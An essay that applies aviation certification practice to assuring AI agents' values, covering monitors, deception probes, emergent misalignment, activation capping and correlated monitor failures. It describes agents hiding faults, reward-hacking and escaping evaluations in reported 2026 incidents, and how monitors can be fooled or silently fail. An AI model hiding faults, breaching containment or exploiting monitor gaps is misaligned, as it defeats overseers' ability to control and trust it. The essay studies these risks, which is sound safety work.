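Tracing fails when part of the program is a neural network. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that people can't directly understand the design of a trained model or trace its details back to the functions it serves.

The draft deals with this largely by keeping its scope very narrow. Its first issue applies only to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and stay fixed afterwards. It stops at level C, so developers can't use it for components that could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, is left to a later issue. That omission alone would exclude most of the AI agents whose values are in question here.

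Under the draft, engineers address conditions of use by setting performance and data quality requirements for the whole system. The presentation calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is reasonable for a camera that finds runways, but an agent that chooses to hide a fault it could repair honestly would also do well on such a measure.

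The two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, the working group's page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more explicit about conditions of use. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that an AI system works safely "within its declared operational domain", meaning the conditions it is intended for. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that training and test data must accurately represent those conditions. Developers may not let a certified system keep learning in service, and EASA will at first limit how critical its job can be. New versions must go through a controlled, documented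 change process.

These rules are not yet in force. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third guidance paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. Meanwhile, EASA has been applying its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions.

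Declaring a domain is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the learned component. Even for a landing camera, someone has to decide how much rain, glare and worn paint to include. A general-purpose agent's domain would have to cover whatever its users might ask for.

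The boundary matters because a system may cross it without giving any sign. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned in the same Halldale article that an AI system outside its domain may make up an answer without telling the user. Aviation handles a component that nobody can analyse by declaring the conditions in which it will work, collecting evidence for those conditions, and keeping it out of the most critical jobs. It has not found a way to justify claims beyond those conditions.

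### The rule applied to an AI's values

By the FAA's definitions, almost every newly trained model counts as a new structure, because existing analysis doesn't adequately predict its behavior. An unchanged model with a new customer looks like a derivative structure, but the developer would still have to justify classifying it that way, because renaming the tools was enough to change behavior in PropensityBench.

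Suppose testers have measured how often the agent that repairs faulty programs hides a fault when honesty requires up to 10 extra hours of work. A customer has jobs where honesty would require 15. The developer fitted a curve to the results at 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours, and it correctly predicted the result at 10. That is encouraging, but the developer can't tell from the curve alone whether the agent's behavior changes at 12.

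Now suppose the developer also knows that the agent hides faults because it loses track of the instruction to report them as the text it is working from gets longer. In the customer's jobs the agent summarises its notes, so it never works from more text than it did in the 10-hour tests. The 15-hour job is then like the thickened wing, outside the tested range in hours but inside it in length of text, which is what matters. To justify relying on the tests, the developer would have to vary the length of the text while holding the hours constant, then vary the hours while holding the length constant, and show that only the length changes the agent's behaviour.

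The FAA's approach to mismatches between predictions and test results is also worth copying. If the developer's model predicts misconduct in 2 percent of runs and the testers see none in 3,000, an aircraft engineer would want to know why the prediction was wrong, even though the result looks good. Perhaps the agent is better than expected, or perhaps it recognised the test.

A developer without such a model, like a manufacturer that relies on tests alone, can ask for approval only within the tested range.

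### The dispute between Achiam and Byrnes

Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks AI developers should follow ordinary engineering practice much more closely. On Twitter in 2021, he called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022, he said the field lacked a specification, hundreds of pages long, setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of use.

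Steven Byrnes replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, which also raises the objection about irreversible steps. He had worked for years at an engineering firm alongside people who built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The sensor worked even though nobody could test it there first.

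According to Byrnes, such teams know exactly what the device must do and what conditions it will meet. They have models that predict the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its components. They also design their tests to produce a lot of data, because a reading that doesn't match the model may reveal something the model left out. The FAA asks for something similar before it accepts an analysis.

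Byrnes thinks general AI fails at the first step, which is specifying what the system should do. An engineer can specify how often a sensor must report a quantity and how much noise the reading may contain. Nobody could have written a specification in 1994 for running a cloud computing business, because that business didn't exist until Amazon invented it. An AI that could found and run such a company would be valuable because nobody can say in advance what it should do.

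He still considers engineering practice the bare minimum for getting a system right the first time in a very new situation, and criticises AI companies for falling far short of it. So he and Achiam agree about the goal but disagree about whether a long specification brings it closer.

One objection is that a specification only needs to list what the AI must not do, as the law already does. Byrnes answers that a capable system that obeys the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. Byrnes adds that if the system reliably obeys the spirit, one line saying "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

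That reply undervalues the 300 pages. Even if they don't make a system obey, they give testers something definite to test against, and error rates stated in advance would let outsiders check the result. OpenAI gave no number for the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, and Achiam's document would supply that kind of number.

A commenter on the essay observes that much of the safety work on current chatbots already consists of writing an enormous specification, with entries on bioweapons, medical advice and whether the model is conscious. The specification grows as models become more capable. Another commenter finds current models fairly easy to align this way. Both remarks explain why the method seems natural to people inside AI companies, but they describe success under conditions people have already met, while Byrnes asks what happens under new ones.

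A third commenter recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies industrial accidents. Designers using her approach specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the states in which some outside event could cause them. They don't have to specify everything the system does. If lightning would destroy a device, its designers treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent. A developer could similarly rule out any state in which an agent holds a payment password and no human checks its transfers. This seems to be the most useful suggestion in the discussion, although it only covers states that somebody thought of.

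Other commenters would apply reliable engineering to things with known physics, such as a switch that cuts power to a data centre or limits on how much computing a model may use. Engineers can analyse a switch very well, but their analysis is not evidence about the AI's values.

Byrnes has the stronger argument about situations beyond the tests. A specification defines good conduct in those situations but gives no reason to expect an AI system to behave that way. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know how to get the understanding that would provide such a reason.

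### Measurements inside the model

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is the most direct candidate for a validated model. Like stress gauges on a test wing, its measurements might reveal an internal change in a language model before it affects the model's behavior.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a simple formula to score deception from a model's internal numbers. They trained it on simple examples, such as responses written under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on harder cases, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the formula caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones.

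The formula therefore kept working somewhat outside its training range. However, it detects deception only in responses the model has already produced, so it does not predict future deception. Rare deception would also be hard to find among the false alarms. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. The researchers consider the performance too weak for a robust defence.

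Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) came closer to prediction in *Persona Vectors*. They compared a model's internal activity when it was told to show a trait, such as flattery, with its activity when it was told to avoid that trait. The difference gave them a direction along which they could measure the model's activity at any moment. The measurement just before the model began to answer correlated with how strongly the trait appeared in the answer, with coefficients of 0.75 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

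This method predicts a model's behavior, but only one answer ahead. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The method worked best when prompts differed in obvious ways, and the researchers expected it to be less reliable for subtle differences. It is promising, but the models tested were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and nobody has yet calibrated it under extreme conditions.

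### Theories of how training shapes values

A good theory of training would let a developer calculate, from what a system learned, how its values will hold up in a new situation. A surprising result in early 2025 showed that researchers were far from having one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o solely on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The original model never gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions, but the fine-tuned model did about 20 percent of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans.

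When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it. This makes sense in hindsight, but the researchers found the effect by accident.

Chen and colleagues later made some progress on predicting such effects. They trained models on flawed data sets and measured how far each model moved along the directions for malice, flattery and making things up. How far a model moved correlated with how much its behavior changed, with coefficients from 0.76 to 0.97. They could also estimate from the data alone, before any training, which data sets would cause a large shift.

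This last result is probably the most useful of the three for a developer, who can use it to spot a problem before the model exists. But the researchers have to choose in advance which traits to measure. In early 2025 few people would have thought to check a set of programming exercises for malice, and a later surprise may involve a trait that nobody is measuring.

Other training results support a theory only loosely. The anti-scheming training made covert actions much rarer in unfamiliar situations, as intended. But somebody would have had to calculate the new rate beforehand and compare it with the result to validate a model in the FAA's sense, as Boeing did with its stress readings.

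### Testbeds

Some conduct is hard to check however good the tests are. If an AI system writes a plan that no human expert can follow, people can't tell whether its description of the plan is honest. A testbed substitutes a similar problem whose answers people can check. Aerospace engineers routinely use testbeds such as vacuum chambers because testing in one costs less than a launch.

Researchers might imitate the gap between what people can check and what they can't by training a model to be honest using only questions that a ten-year-old could check, then testing it on questions that require a doctorate. Experts can grade those answers, so the researchers find out whether honesty carried over. If a training method often fails this test, nobody should trust it to keep a model honest on questions that no expert can check.

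Another kind of testbed contains a deliberately planted fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three found the aim, using methods that included interpretability and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

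The result suggests that access to more than a model's behaviour matters, though the evidence comes from four teams studying one model. Planted faults can also be too easy to find. In some earlier contests to detect hidden triggers in models, simple search methods did well because most of the triggers happened to be simple. A testbed needs many kinds of faults, including some planted by people trying to beat the detection tools.

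Testbeds come closest to what the FAA's rule requires, because they give developers experience with a method rather than with a single model. If a developer uses one method to predict how honesty will carry over in 40 different testbeds, and all 40 predictions are close, the method's true failure rate on problems of that kind could still be as high as 7 percent. That bound also assumes that the real problem is of the same kind as the testbeds, which is the point in doubt.

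The developer can reduce that doubt somewhat by grading the testbeds by size of gap. The method holds up well over a widening gap if its predictions are off by 1 percentage point when the questions get one school year harder and by 2 points when they get ten years harder, but not if the error grows from 1 point to 15. OpenAI's simulations of deployment begin such a record, but only for ordinary use, where the gap is small. Nobody will be able to measure the error for the widest gap, which is to work that no human can check.

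## Keeping the system inside the approved range

A developer who can't justify claims beyond the tests can still approve an AI system for the conditions the tests covered. The approval is then only as reliable as the methods that keep the system in those conditions. Engineers use written limits that people follow, automatic controls that block excessive commands, and relief devices that act when the load is already too high.

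### Manuals, flight computers and valves

The invented airliner's flight manual sets a speed limit of 310 knots. Limits like this are easy to impose, and they can change with the aircraft's condition. EASA's *K25.1 General* (2005) distinguishes operational limitations, which can apply before departure (on fuel or payload, for example), from flight limitations, which apply after a failure in flight. A crew whose equipment has failed may have to fly more slowly or avoid severe weather, so the approved range shrinks when the aircraft loses a protection.

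Automatic protection works even when the crew doesn't follow the limits. On Airbus airliners with electronic controls, the computers normally limit the load factor to 2.5 with the flaps up, however hard the pilot pulls. The Falcon 6X, a business jet, has a limiter that keeps the pilot from reaching the demonstrated flight diving speed, whether by accident or on purpose. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2022) for this jet also require that the limiter not hinder pilots from reaching any speed up to the overspeed warning in routine flight. Protection is faulty if it restricts operation within the approved range. An AI filter that blocks ordinary work has the same fault, and users soon look for ways around it.

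The conditions that make a crew need automatic protection can also disable it. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The computers no longer had reliable speeds, so they disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without stall protection. A pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

A relief valve is a simple way to keep a pressure vessel inside its approved range. Under the ASME code, the valve must open at or below the vessel's maximum working pressure, and it must usually be large enough to keep the pressure from rising more than 10 percent above that maximum. If the maximum is 100 pounds per square inch, the pressure peaks at 110 at most, and the maker has already tested the vessel with water at 130. The valve keeps the vessel inside its tested range even if the operator and the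 control system both fail, because the pressure itself pushes the valve open against its spring.

Valves fail too. In 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened correctly but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and for more than two hours the operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping through it.

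All three means have counterparts for an AI agent.

| Means | Aircraft or vessel | AI agent | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written limit | 310 knots in the flight manual | An instruction not to make payments | The crew's discipline, or the agent's values |
| Automatic protection | A limiter in the flight computer | Software that checks actions and blocks forbidden ones | Correct readings, and no way around the check |
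| Relief device | A valve that opens at a set pressure | A bank that refuses transfers above a daily total | A simple mechanism that the agent can't alter |

A written limit is a much weaker safeguard for an agent than for an aircraft. An airline crew's obedience to a speed limit doesn't depend on the strength of the wing. But an agent's obedience to its instructions is one of the dispositions the approved range is meant to protect, so if its values fail, it will probably stop obeying the limit too.

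### When the protection itself may fail

Some airliners have lighter wings because computers automatically raise the ailerons near the wingtips when the pilot pulls up, which reduces the load on the outer wing. If this system fails, the wing has to carry the full load. Designers therefore have to decide how strong the wing should be, given that the system usually works.

US law addresses this in 14 CFR 25.302. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added the rule, effective 26 September 2024, and it was still in the eCFR's *Title 14* in July 2026. The FAA had imposed similar conditions on individual aircraft since 1999, and EASA put them in its own rules in December 2005. The US and EASA rules both apply only to structure whose failure could prevent safe flight and landing.

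While the system works, engineers may count on its help when they calculate limit loads, and the usual factor of 1.5 applies. They must also check somewhat beyond limit conditions, because a system can stop helping there, for example when an aileron reaches the end of its travel. They may skip this check if design features prevent the aircraft from exceeding those conditions.

For a failed system, the factor depends on probability. Let P be the chance of the failure per flight hour, and T the average number of hours the aircraft spends in the failed state. Their product, Q, is the probability that the aircraft is in that state.

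| Loads to withstand | Factor of safety |
|---|---|
| Those at the moment of failure | 1.5 if P is at least 1 in 100,000, falling to 1.25 at 1 in a billion |
| Those that may occur afterwards, with the system still failed | 1.5 if Q is 1, falling to 1.0 at 1 in 100,000 |

For the later loads, the factor is 1.5 + 0.1 × log₁₀ Q, so it falls by 0.1 each time Q falls tenfold. If P is greater than 1 in 1,000 per hour, the factor for these loads must be 1.5 whatever Q is.

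Suppose the invented airliner's wing must carry 100 units of bending at limit load with the system working, and its designers give it a strength of 150. With the system failed, the same manoeuvre produces 125 units. The system fails once in 10,000 hours. If the crew gets a warning and mechanics repair the system after the flight, the aircraft spends about 5 hours in the failed state. Q is then 0.0005 and the factor is about 1.17, so the wing passes because it needs a strength of only 146.

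If the failure stays hidden until an inspection, and the aircraft spends 500 hours in the failed state on average, Q is 0.05. The factor rises to about 1.37 and the required strength to 171, so the same wing is no longer strong enough, even though the only change is how long the failure goes unnoticed. The rule also requires a warning to the crew, because the wing's actual factor with the system failed is 150/125, or 1.2, and crews must know about any failure that takes it below 1.25.

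In its 2022 proposal, the FAA argued that probability estimates are not precise enough to support a sliding scale. It proposed a fixed factor of 1.5, both at the moment of failure and afterwards. The later factor would drop to 1.0 if the crew would know about the failure at once, and to 1.25 if the failure was hidden but extremely remote. Almost every organisation that commented wanted the American rule to match the European one more closely. The FAA agreed, and observed that its special conditions, which used the same formulas, had provided a satisfactory level of safety.

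The original doubt was reasonable. If the system in the example fails ten times as often as the maker estimates, the required factor rises from 1.17 to 1.27, and a wing that seemed to pass is too weak. But the wing would need a strength of only 159, about 6 percent more than it has, so even a large error raises the requirement modestly on the sliding scale. The FAA also kept a safeguard that the European text doesn't state, which requires manufacturers to assume that any single failure can happen, however improbable it looks in the calculation.

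An AI developer can apply this reasoning. Suppose a monitor stops an agent's job when being honest would require more than 10 extra hours of work, and the monitor silently stops working once in 10,000 hours. If each failure goes unnoticed for a month, the agent works unprotected about 7 percent of the time. A daily check with a planted violation reduces this to at most 0.24 percent, and an hourly check to 0.01 percent. The more time the agent spends unprotected, the stronger the case for switching the monitor off and testing the agent on jobs where honesty requires well over 10 extra hours.

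Manufacturers are exempt from studying how the system behaves in conditions that the aircraft can't reach, but the structure still needs its factor of safety. AI developers will be tempted to misread this exemption as permission to replace testing with containment.

### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between the booster's segments. Cold rubber springs back more slowly, so hot gas may get past before the seal closes.

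On the coldest earlier flight, a year before, the seals had been at about 53 °F, and gas had blown past some of them. The engineers recommended against launching with seals colder than that. NASA managers objected strongly, and one complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

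The air was 36 °F when the space shuttle Challenger lifted off. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven crew members died. The presidential commission on the accident estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28 °F, some 25 degrees colder than the coldest seals flown before.

The engineers' limit was the edge of the tested range. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the seals, so nothing stopped the countdown automatically, and enforcing the limit depended on a telephone conference. During the conference, the burden of proof shifted to the engineers. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, later testified that his team had ended up trying to prove that the seals wouldn't work, which it could not do. Under an operating limit, by contrast, the people who want to go beyond the tested range have to show that doing so is safe.

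In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman criticised the managers' use of numbers. The managers claimed a "safety factor of three" because hot gas had eroded a seal by one-third of its radius on an earlier flight, while a seal in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep.

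Feynman answered by comparing the erosion to a crack in a bridge. If a bridge is designed to carry a certain load without damage, and that load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor even though it hasn't collapsed, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The erosion was likewise a sign that something was wrong. Nobody understood why it was deeper on some flights than on others, so nobody could say that it would stop at a third the next time. Managers predicted erosion from a fitted curve, and some measurements were twice as high as the curve.

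A developer can make the same mistake with blocked actions. If an agent tries 30 times to reach a forbidden system and the software stops every attempt, the developer may report a perfect record. The software worked, but an agent with good values should not have tried at all. Each attempt is a sign of a fault in the agent, and counting the attempts as evidence of safety would be like counting the two-thirds of the seal that remained.

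### Declaring the range

Makers of automated vehicles call the approved range an operational design domain. SAE International's standard J3016 defines it as the operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed, including restrictions on weather, place and time of day. For example, in 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Mercedes-Benz a permit for its Drive Pilot system to drive on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour.

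J3016 also covers what happens at the boundary. At level 3, the system asks a human to take over. At level 4, it must be able to bring the car to a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside. The boundary is useful because the car can use its speed, the map, the clock and its rain sensor to detect most of it.

Software can easily check some parts of an AI agent's range, such as the hours a job has taken, the length of the text the agent is working from, and its tools and permissions. Other parts can't be checked until the agent reaches them. For example, nobody can tell from a job description that being honest about an undiscovered fault will require 15 extra hours. A developer may therefore have to limit something easy to observe, such as total hours, and set the limit low enough to keep these hidden demands in range as well.

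*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists constraint-based claims as one of three types of claim in an AI safety case. For the program-repairing agent, such a claim might be that it hides faults in fewer than one job in 1,000, as long as each job lasts under eight hours and the agent has no access to payments or the internet. This is far easier to support than a claim about the agent's honesty in general. Three thousand test jobs within these limits, with no hidden faults, would support the claimed fault rate, but separate evidence is needed to show that the limits are enforced.

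Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications run on another company's model and that the application's owner has no control over updates to it, a problem carmakers have to a lesser degree. The declared range should therefore name the version of the model.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

When nobody can list the limits in advance, a detector might flag situations unlike those in training. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for images. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) compared their detector with an older method, with both set to accept 95 percent of familiar images. In one comparison, the older method also accepted 34.7 percent of unfamiliar images, while theirs accepted 4.3 percent.

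Even with the better figure, false alarms would far outnumber real ones, as with the formula that scores deception. If one task in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 53 would be real, and people who have to check that many alarms to find a real one tend to stop checking carefully.

The image test was also fairly easy, because the unfamiliar pictures came from a different collection. In Plaut's CoinRun experiment, where only a coin had moved, elaborate detectors did no better than chance. One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation, so an agent that had been stuck for a long time was more likely to have asked. Plaut notes that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If the agent's mistaken goal were to delete files, help would often arrive too late.

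### Agents that stop and ask

Plaut's research agenda is partly about what an agent should do once it notices it is uncertain. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on surfaces that held only mugs and ingredients. In somebody's kitchen, a vase is in the way. Breaking it could be good, bad or unimportant, and all three are consistent with what the robot learned, so better training on the same data can't settle the question.

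Plaut proposes that the agent recognise this and ask a human, then wait or take a safe action until the answer comes. One person could then supervise many agents, because most of them wouldn't need help at any given moment. He argues that constant supervision becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and that people often react too slowly to check every action.

Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* by explicitly instructing 12 language models to quit a task when it seemed too risky to continue. In simulated tasks with software tools, average safety scores rose by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. That is a good tradeoff, though it was measured in simulation and the models had no special training to quit.

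Plaut concedes that a badly misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He wants developers to train agents to be uncertain about their true objective, so that asking helps them achieve it. He doesn't intend his approach as a monitor for catching misaligned agents after release. If the training works, stopping at the edge of the range becomes one of the agent's values. It then needs the same tests as the others, including whether the agent still asks when asking will delay it by 15 hours.

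### Capping a model's internal state

A more direct method acts on the model's internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models play hundreds of characters and recorded this activity. The main direction of variation ran from characters similar to the usual helpful assistant, such as a consultant, to very different ones, such as a ghost. In some long conversations, especially emotional ones and discussions about the nature of AI, the models drifted away from the assistant end and became more likely to give harmful replies.

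The researchers then stopped the drift with activation capping. Let h be the list of numbers that represents the model's state at some layer, v the direction towards the assistant (with length 1), and τ the lower edge of the normal range along it. The capped state is:

h + max(0, τ − h·v) × v

If the model's position along the direction is 12 and the lower edge is 20, the formula adds 8 units to move the model back to the edge. If the position is 25, the formula changes nothing. A flight computer limits the load factor in much the same way, intervening only when the load factor reaches the limit.

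Capping roughly halved the rate of harmful replies to prompts that tried to draw the model into a harmful persona. Scores on capability tests, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed about the same. This is a very good result for a protection that needs no retraining, but about half of the harmful replies still got through. In aviation, a limiter that stopped only half of all overspeeds would not justify flying with a weaker wing.

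The cap also controls only one quantity. An agent that hides a fault to please its user may still be behaving like an assistant, in which case the cap would not correct it. Lu and colleagues studied conversations, so their results are at best indirect evidence about a month-long job. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the cap out.

### Leaving the range without permission

An AI agent can increase its own capabilities while it works, whereas an aircraft can't fit itself with larger engines in flight. The agent might find a password, start more copies of itself or reach a network that its developers meant to close off. Each of these steps changes the conditions that define its approved range, so the agent can leave that range by its own actions, sometimes simply because leaving helps it finish the task.

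AI systems left their approved range several times in 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes the July evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

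Anthropic disclosed similar cases at the end of July. Three of its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during evaluations that the testers had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

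These were cyber evaluations or training runs in which some of the agents were assigned to attack computers, so they are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do the same. They are much stronger evidence about containment, because both companies had limits in place and expert staff, and the agents still reached real systems. A claim that an agent "cannot leave" its test environment therefore needs its own evidence, as a claim about a limiter does in aviation. Evaluation awareness may increase the risk, because an agent that thinks everything it encounters is part of an exercise has less reason to hold back.

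A developer can sort the limits by whether the agent could change them. A time limit on jobs is weak if the agent's own program tracks the time, since the agent may be able to edit the counter. The limit is much stronger if a separate machine enforces it by cutting the connection when time runs out. A password that expires after an hour limits how long the agent can use it, even if the agent copies it. Often the best protection is to keep the password out of the environment where the agent works.

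### Why layers need to fail independently

Since no single protection is reliable enough, developers use several. As with AI systems that police each other, the benefit depends on whether the protections fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed in the same situations, which is no better than using one technique.

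For two layers, the exact rule is:

chance that both fail = chance that A fails × chance that B fails when A has failed

The last term is easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden transfer in one job in 100, and a monitor misses one forbidden transfer in 100 in tests. Multiplying these rates gives one missed forbidden transfer in 10,000 jobs. But if the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, an argument that persuades the agent that a transfer is legitimate may well persuade the monitor too. If the monitor misses half of the forbidden transfers the agent attempts, the rate is one in 200 jobs, 50 times higher.

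The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems for its controls, but in 1989 debris from a burst engine disabled all three on United Airlines flight 232. More than 100 people died. The FAA's *AC 25.1309 1B*, its guidance on safety assessments, has a section on such common-cause failures.

The FAA now also forbids any design in which a single system failure could cause a catastrophe, apart from a few kinds of failure that other rules cover. Where two failures together could cause a catastrophe, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show that adding another backup is impractical. The probabilities of the hidden failures must also add up to no more than one in 1,000. A backup gives no protection if it has broken without anyone noticing, and the same is true of an AI monitor.

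Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven general causes of failure, such as a sudden growth in abilities. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though some overlap less than others. A less reliable technique may therefore be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails in different situations. Their analysis is theoretical and mainly covers training and design. They left out monitoring and evaluation, which they consider promising additional layers because these methods work so differently.

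A relief device, such as a bank's daily payment limit, is valuable for the same reason. The limit doesn't depend on the agent's values, the monitor's judgement or a detector of unfamiliar situations, so it still holds if a clever argument defeats all three. However, it covers only payments, and most of the harm an agent could do isn't measured by anything that could trigger a limit.

A developer can partly measure how much two monitors' failures depend on each other. Suppose each monitor misses 5 percent of planted violations. In 10,000 trials each misses about 500, and if they fail independently, about 25 violations should get past both. If 300 do, adding the second monitor has still reduced the misses from 500, but by far less than independence would predict. Even this count is probably too favourable, because testers choose the planted violations without knowing where the gaps are, while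 an agent that tries one route after another until something works is searching for those gaps.

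## Deciding when an approval no longer holds

Limits and monitors can keep an AI system inside its tested range, but the system itself may change after the tests. Aviation approvals account for this kind of change, because an aircraft's certificate stays valid only while the aircraft matches its approved design and its owner maintains it as the rules require.

### Fatigue and inspection

Repeated loads can crack metal even when each one is far too small to break it. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954, one after 1,290 flights and the other after about 900. In de Havilland's tests, a section of the cabin had survived about 18,000 pressure cycles before failing. But engineers had first loaded that section to about twice its working pressure, which left the metal around its windows more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the airliners. The test therefore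 overstated how long the airliners would last.

Under 14 CFR 25.571, an airliner manufacturer now needs evidence from full-scale fatigue tests. If the model enters service before those tests end, no aircraft of that model may fly more than half the cycles that the test airframe has completed. The manufacturer must also state a number of flights or hours beyond which its evidence no longer supports the maintenance programme, so the approval includes an expiry point.

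Inspectors have to find a crack before it becomes dangerous. Suppose they could first detect a crack in the invented airliner's wing at 20,000 flights, and the wing would be too weak to carry limit load at 32,000. An inspection every 4,000 flights gives them three chances to find it. If each inspection has a 90 percent chance of finding the crack, independently of the others, the chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000. If they inspect only every 12,000 flights, they get one chance, and the probability of missing the crack is one in ten.

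An agent that keeps notes or memories from one job to the next changes with use, even though its language model's weights don't wear out, so it needs regular inspections as an aircraft does. Engineers set the interval between aircraft inspections from measured rates of crack growth, but nobody has measured how quickly an agent's conduct goes from slightly wrong to dangerous. If that takes three days, a weekly test may well come too late.

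### When a changed aircraft needs fresh approval

Manufacturers keep modifying aircraft after certification. Under 14 CFR 21.101, the changed aircraft must normally meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for the change, not those that applied to the original. The manufacturer may keep to older rules if the change is not significant. It may also do so for areas that the change doesn't affect, or where the newer rules would add little safety or be impractical.

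A change automatically counts as significant in either of two cases:

- the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction;
- the assumptions behind the original certification are no longer valid.

The FAA also has to consider each change together with earlier relevant ones, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by dividing a large change into small ones. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine nearly everything, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

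The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an approval can rest on an outdated version of a design. During development, Boeing changed the software function that later pushed the planes' noses down in the two crashes. It increased how far the function could move the horizontal tail at each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and extended the function to low speeds. Some of the FAA staff who reviewed the aircraft still had the smaller figure.

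The criterion about assumptions suits AI better than the one about construction, because a small change to a model's files can have large effects. To apply it, a developer has to write down the assumptions behind a value test at the time of the test. Otherwise nobody can check later whether they still hold.

### The submersible *Titan*

OceanGate, an American company, built *Titan* to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. On 18 June 2023 the submersible imploded during a descent, killing all five people on board.

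Owners of deep-diving submersibles usually ask an independent standards body, called a classification society, to review the design, witness critical tests and survey the vessel at intervals. OceanGate originally planned to do this but dropped the plan in 2018 because its chief executive thought the process would take too long, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). The company later described *Titan* as "experimental".

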